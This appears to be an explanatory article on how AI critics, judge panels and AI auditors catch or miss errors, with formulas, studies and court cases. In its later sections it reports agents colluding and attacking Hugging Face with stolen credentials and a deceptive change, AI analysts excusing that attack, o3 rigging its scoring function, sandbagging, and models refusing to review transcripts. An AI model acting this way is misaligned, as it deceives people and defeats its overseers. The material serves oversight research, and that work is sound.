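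Tanveer's software failed open, counting an empty or unreadable review as an acceptance. This happened with 16 of gpt-oss-20b's 100 reviews because of the provider's limit on tokens per minute. Tanveer points out that the critic's true recall may be higher than 56% as a result. The same rule could hide false rejections. If all 16 reviews concerned correct answers, gpt-oss-20b rejected 1 of the 36 correct answers it finished reviewing, or about 3%. That is still far below 35%, unless most of the unfinished reviews would have ended in rejection.

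An earlier run had lost 29% of this critic's reviews in the same way. To shorten the prompts, Tanveer then showed every critic only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so the critics judged the longer solutions without seeing their opening steps. The shorter prompt also changed the behavior of the weakest critic, Llama, which had returned mostly empty text with the original prompt.

The experiment, which Tanveer calls a pilot, covers one generator, one round of revision and one set of problems with numerical answers. The improvement from 52% to 64% is statistically clear, but the difference between 58% and 64% is not. The critics differed in ability as well as family. None was a stronger model from the generator's own family, so gpt-oss-20b may have done well because it was better at mathematics, not because it came from a different family.

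### The chance that both models accept an error

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *False agreement* occurs when both models accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that its probability depends only on the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors.

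Suppose that two models judge the same 1,000 false claims about the shop's policies. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of these variables are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁ × *E*₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, *FA*. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

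*covariance* = *FA* − *p*₁*p*₂

The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. If the first model accepts 10% of the false claims and the second accepts 5%, the formula gives these results:

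| Correlation | False claims that both accept, of 1,000 | Share of the second model's errors that the first one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the false agreement rate is 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises it to about 2.5%. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the second model accepts only 5% of the claims.

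The second model's accuracy can matter more than how much it differs from the first. With a correlation of 0.3, halving the second model's error rate to 2.5% lowers false agreement to 1.7%. Keeping the original error rate and lowering the correlation to 0.2 gives 1.8%. If the shop chose a critic with a correlation of 0.2 but an error rate of 10%, false agreement would rise to 2.8%.

Software engineers faced the same problem before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, which then ran on a million test inputs. The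 individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. An input that is hard for one programmer is often hard for others too, even when they work separately.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate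 models, even when they came from different companies.

Errors that a judge model shares with the models it grades distort their scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever this judge had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially models related to it.

Judges that assess written answers also favor models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models' answers were beyond what their accuracy would predict, then had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate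 on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. For all nine judges, similarity still predicted higher grades after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so stronger critics may not fix this.

These results seem to favor choosing a critic from another family, but Gorbett and colleagues found that this does little to reduce false agreement. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with sizes from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. For this comparison, they didn't use the models' written verdicts. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, and tried two ways of fitting them:

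| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With the mass-mean probe, pairing across families cut the correlation by more than a quarter but lowered false agreement by less than a point. With the logistic probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

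This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the mass-mean correlation fell from 0.364 to 0.295. At an error rate of about 21%, the formula predicts that this would lower false agreement by 0.21 × 0.79 × 0.069, or 1.1 points, close to the 0.9 points Gorbett and colleagues measured. The reduction was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

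Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

### Why a second model can still help

Tanveer's result doesn't contradict this, because the critic from another family won mainly by leaving correct answers alone and writing critiques that led to more repairs, not by missing fewer errors. The false-agreement formula covers neither advantage, since it counts only the false claims that both models accept. The critic from another family missed 21 of the 48 wrong answers, while the self-critic missed only 7. Up to 16 of those 21 may be unreadable reviews, which leaves at least 5 real misses.

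The two studies also tested different setups. Gorbett and colleagues paired different models from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, whereas Tanveer's generator reviewed its own work. Gorbett and colleagues also used fixed claims, so no model judged its own text. Their results therefore would not show any tendency of models to accept their own errors, which Jin and colleagues measured.

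A larger study compared all three arrangements. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, in a loop where the generator keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer. They measured the benefit as

*gain* = *share of accepted answers that are correct* − *generator's accuracy*

If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the critic accepts are correct, the gain from using the critic is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger with another model from the same family, and largest with a model from a different family. The critic accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

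Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. As in Stav and colleagues' tests, gains were larger on tasks that are easy to check (here, mathematics and logic puzzles) than on factual questions. This loop only filters answers, so the results don't show whether critiques from another model family are more useful to a reviser.

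For long documents and code, a second model may be most useful as an addition to the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials.

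But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 57%, on the 29 pieces where the two could be compared. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so GPT-5.4's skill could explain much of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude on its own.

The study has weaknesses that may favor GPT-5.4. A program matched the reviews to error descriptions written in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against the original output.

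For the shop, this evidence supports testing several critics on the bot's actual replies and choosing based on how many bad replies each one catches and how many good ones it wrongly rejects. If two perform about equally well, the one from a different model family than the bot's is the better choice.

### Panels of critics

A team that can't decide between critics could use several and let them vote. If nine judges were each right about two thirds of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right far more often than any one of them. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide how two sentences were logically related, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

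Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

*effective votes* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

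The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

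Ambiguous questions explain only part of this, since the panel was worth 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The two most similar judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with only the best judge from each family was worth slightly fewer votes than all nine judges together.

Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Together, the 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. This panel outperformed every one of its members. Even Kohli's panel did better than its average member, which was right about 68% of the time. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, but a developer with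 enough labeled examples to identify the best judge may not need the others.

Critics don't have to decide by majority. Suppose the shop adds a second critic as good as its first, with a recall of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, and that the correlation between their verdicts is 0.3 on both wrong and correct replies. For the bot that gets 100 of 1,000 replies wrong, the results would be:

| Rule | Wrong replies rejected, of 100 | Correct replies rejected, of 900 |
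|---|---|---|
| One critic | 80 | 45 |
| Reject if either critic objects | 91 | 75 |
| Reject only if both object | 69 | 15 |

If staff read the rejected replies, it makes sense to reject a reply when either critic objects, because this catches 11 more errors than one critic alone, though it raises 30 more false alarms. If a reviser acts on every rejection, requiring both critics to object is safer. This misses 11 more errors than one critic does, but it risks damaging only a third as many correct replies.

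### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without this information. They ask each model to judge two claims separately, exactly one of which must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

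The rate of false agreement is at least the share of pairs for which this happens. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test reveals 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. In the experiments, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset.

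The shop could ask its bot and its critic whether a customer can return headphones on day 40, and separately whether it is too late to return them. If both models answer yes to both questions, the shop has found a shared error without looking up the policy. But if both models answer as if the return period were 60 days, their answers will be wrong but consistent, and the test will miss the error. Someone has to compare the answers with the returns page to catch it.

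## Where have critics approved errors in practice?

Courts and outside investigators have documented several cases in which a language model checked faulty work and approved it. Few involve a formal revision loop, and in the two court cases a lawyer simply asked chatbots to check something. But a lawyer who files a brief because a chatbot approved it relies on the model much as the shop does when it sends a reply because its critic accepted the draft.

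### Asking ChatGPT whether its own cases were real

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, and ChatGPT generated fake ones. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the brief for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited before signing it and filing it on March 1, 2023.

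Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

Schwartz gave two conflicting accounts of asking ChatGPT whether the case was real, according to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). In May, he suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. In June, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. If the June account is true, ChatGPT approved its own error, but nobody relied on the approval.

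Schwartz's questions were fairly neutral, so their wording probably didn't cause the wrong answer. But they gave ChatGPT only the name of a case, which ChatGPT had made up. Another model given only the name might have done no better. Looking up the citation would have exposed the error, because the volume and page number given for *Varghese* belong to a different case. Schwartz had searched for the decision and failed to find it, but he testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

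Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Judge Castel couldn't find them either and ordered copies. LoDuca then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling wasn't real. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions.

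### Running a brief through other AI tools

Two years later, another lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, did use other models as a check. He told the California Court of Appeal in *Noland v. Land* (2025) that he had drafted the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run them through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and the reply brief contained many more.

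Most of the cases the brief cited were real this time, so checking that they existed would not have been enough to catch its errors. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but that decision never mentions summary judgment. It also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to a decision that contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics". A short program could have caught both errors by searching the text of the decisions.

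The ruling doesn't include Mostafavi's prompts or the replies he received, so it's unclear why the check failed. The tools may have seen only the brief, with no way to look up the decisions, or they may have corrected the grammar without checking the law. Mostafavi blamed the fabrications on his use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, so some of the checking tools may also have added fake quotations. The case shows that fabricated quotations got past several models, but it's poor evidence of how well those models check quotations when they have the text of the decisions.

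The opposing lawyers apparently missed the fabrications too, and seem to have learned of them only when the judges, who had found them, asked Mostafavi to explain himself. The California Court of Appeal made him pay a $10,000 sanction to the court, and gave the opposing lawyers none of it because they hadn't caught the fabrications. It published the decision as a warning that lawyers must personally read every authority they cite. Later California panels have agreed that lawyers can't delegate this reading to any technology, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

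### Finding a fault and excusing it

A critic can also find a real problem and approve the work anyway. In early runs of Anthropic's coding experiments, a critic that tested applications built by another agent would find genuine faults, then dismiss them as minor and pass the work. The engineer who built the system had to revise the critic's instructions repeatedly before its verdicts were reasonable.

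Anthropic's critic found the right faults but gave the wrong verdict. Shao and colleagues closed the opposite loophole, which let their critic of mathematical proofs give the right score for an invented reason. One remedy for Anthropic's problem is to have ordinary software set the verdict from the critic's list of faults. The proof-writing agent Rethlas does this by accepting only proofs with no reported errors or gaps. This works only if the critic also lists faults it rates as minor.

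Two AI reviewers excused something much more serious in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

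The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, together about as long as 10,000 novels, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also taken part in the attack, although about 95% of the attacking agents ran a different one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls these AI analysts "often-unreliable" and describes several of their mistakes.

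In the most striking case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the behavior, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board where the agents were organizing the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

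Here the second reviewer moved the assessment further from the truth instead of correcting the first. Both reviewers were the same model, and both were reading about the attack from an attacker's point of view. METR noticed that the model tended to accept an agent's own view of events without question. Rethlas avoids a similar problem by hiding the generator's notes from its critic. An investigator can't set aside an agent's reasoning as easily, because it is some of the best evidence of what the agent intended.

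The AI analysts made simpler mistakes too. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found these errors, at least one of them only after some time, and expect others remain. They saw no specific sign that an analyst had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

Changing the prompts improved the results somewhat, but METR still believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. However, three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, so without the AI analysts they would realistically have known far less about the attack. The analysts' reports were also hard to check because they ran to well over a thousand pages.

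### When the person checking has an AI assistant

In all these cases except Anthropic's, a person was the last check before a document reached a court or the public. People are good at checking a model's work partly because they make different mistakes from the model. An October study suggests that people lose much of this advantage when they see the model's answers first.

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions covered facts, reasoning, bias, deception by AI systems and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

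In one condition, people worked alone. In another, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers to each question, with a short reason for each. The team tried to discourage people from simply deferring to Sonnet by putting its suggestions in random order and hiding how confident it was. The table converts the published percentages into results for 1,000 questions. It separates the questions that Sonnet got right on its own from those it got wrong:

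| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

On questions Sonnet got wrong, the suggestions lowered people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. A team that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this, because the suggestions helped on questions Sonnet got right and the overall figure barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

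When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% of the time on a test about values, even though they couldn't see which suggestion was Sonnet's top choice. Perhaps Sonnet's wrong top choices are also the answers people find most plausible.

In a third condition, Gemini split each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method was designed to use people's judgment where Gemini had low confidence, but this was rare. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so most people were reviewing its answers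 instead of supplying their own.

The effects varied a lot by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on a set of questions about bias by more than 30 points. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points, possibly because Sonnet couldn't search the web when it made them. When people judged detailed, unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

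Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change. They also defined "wrong" by the answers each model gave on its own, which were not always the ones it suggested to people. Still, two methods with two models produced a similar drop, so people were probably deferring to the assistant.

If a perfect judge had picked the better answer on every question, Sonnet and the unassisted people together would have scored 78.0%, compared with about 72% for Sonnet and people who had seen its suggestions. So when the shop's staff review a reply, it would make sense for them to write down their own answer before they see the critic's verdict. Deciding who is right when the two disagree is harder. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, most of them based on confidence. On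 average, even the best rule for each setup did slightly worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. The shop's staff can do better by checking the returns page.

### Sorting the failures by cause

These cases have five main causes, and some cases have several:

| Cause | Where it occurred | How clear the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asked a model to vouch for its own output | *Mata* | Clear, though Schwartz may not have believed the answer |
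| The critic had no evidence to check against | *Mata*, possibly *Noland* | Clear for Schwartz's questions, unknown for Mostafavi's tools |
| Two models made the same mistake | METR's two analysts, possibly *Noland* | Good for METR, since both analysts played down the same act |
| The critic found a fault and excused it | Anthropic's coding critic, METR's analysts | Good, from the people who ran both systems |
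| A person stopped checking | *Mata*, *Noland*, probably the people with AI help | Clear in court, where the lawyers admitted it |

Shared mistakes are the hardest of these to establish from a single case. When two models approve the same false quotation, they may share a misconception, or they may both lack the text of the decision. Research on correlated errors suggests that a different model could help with a misconception, but a model that lacks the text needs access to it. Mostafavi filed 21 fake quotations despite using several models.

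In both court cases, the lawyers could have prevented the damage despite the models' failures by reading the cited decisions, which would have exposed the fakes. METR's investigators did check some of their analysts' work, but there was far too much to check it all. Requiring a person to read everything can work for a brief with 23 quotations, but not for 1,300 transcripts that often run to millions of tokens each.

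### How often do AI auditors miss misbehavior?

Individual cases show that critics can approve errors, but not how often they do. They are also a skewed sample, because a citation is easy to prove fake and so ends up in a court ruling, while a subtle misreading of a real decision may never be discovered. Measuring how often critics fail requires a set of examples with known answers.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors after reading METR's doubts about its AI analysts. They used transcripts of AI agents that METR had collected earlier and human reviewers had labeled for misbehavior. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, looked for the same misbehavior. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. All five models caught this.

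With the false-rejection rate at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating of this kind and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. These auditors did much better than METR's experience might suggest, but their job was easier because they had to decide whether a transcript contained a particular kind of misbehavior, while METR's analysts had to reconstruct a complicated attack and describe it fairly. Most of the sandbagging examples came from agents that researchers had instructed to underperform, so auditors might do better or worse on agents that sandbag unprompted.

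Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. In a system that fails open, such refusals would count as approvals.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but unsuitable when it's essential to catch nearly every case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with the rates above catches 80 of them and approves the other 20. It also wrongly flags 495 clean transcripts, so only about 14% of its flags are right.

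The same auditor can still estimate the total, because its error rates are known. If *q* is the true share of bad transcripts, *R* is the recall and *f* is the false-rejection rate, then

*flagged share* = *q* × *R* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*flagged share* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)

Here the auditor flags 575 of 10,000 transcripts, or 5.75%, so *q* is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, which is correct.

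This works best when misbehavior is common. Suppose the auditor's false-rejection rate on new transcripts is 5.5%, but the developer still assumes 5%. If 20% of the transcripts are bad, the formula gives 20.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 1% are bad, it gives about 1.7%, an overestimate of two thirds. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so even a small error in the assumed false-rejection rate can greatly distort the estimate.
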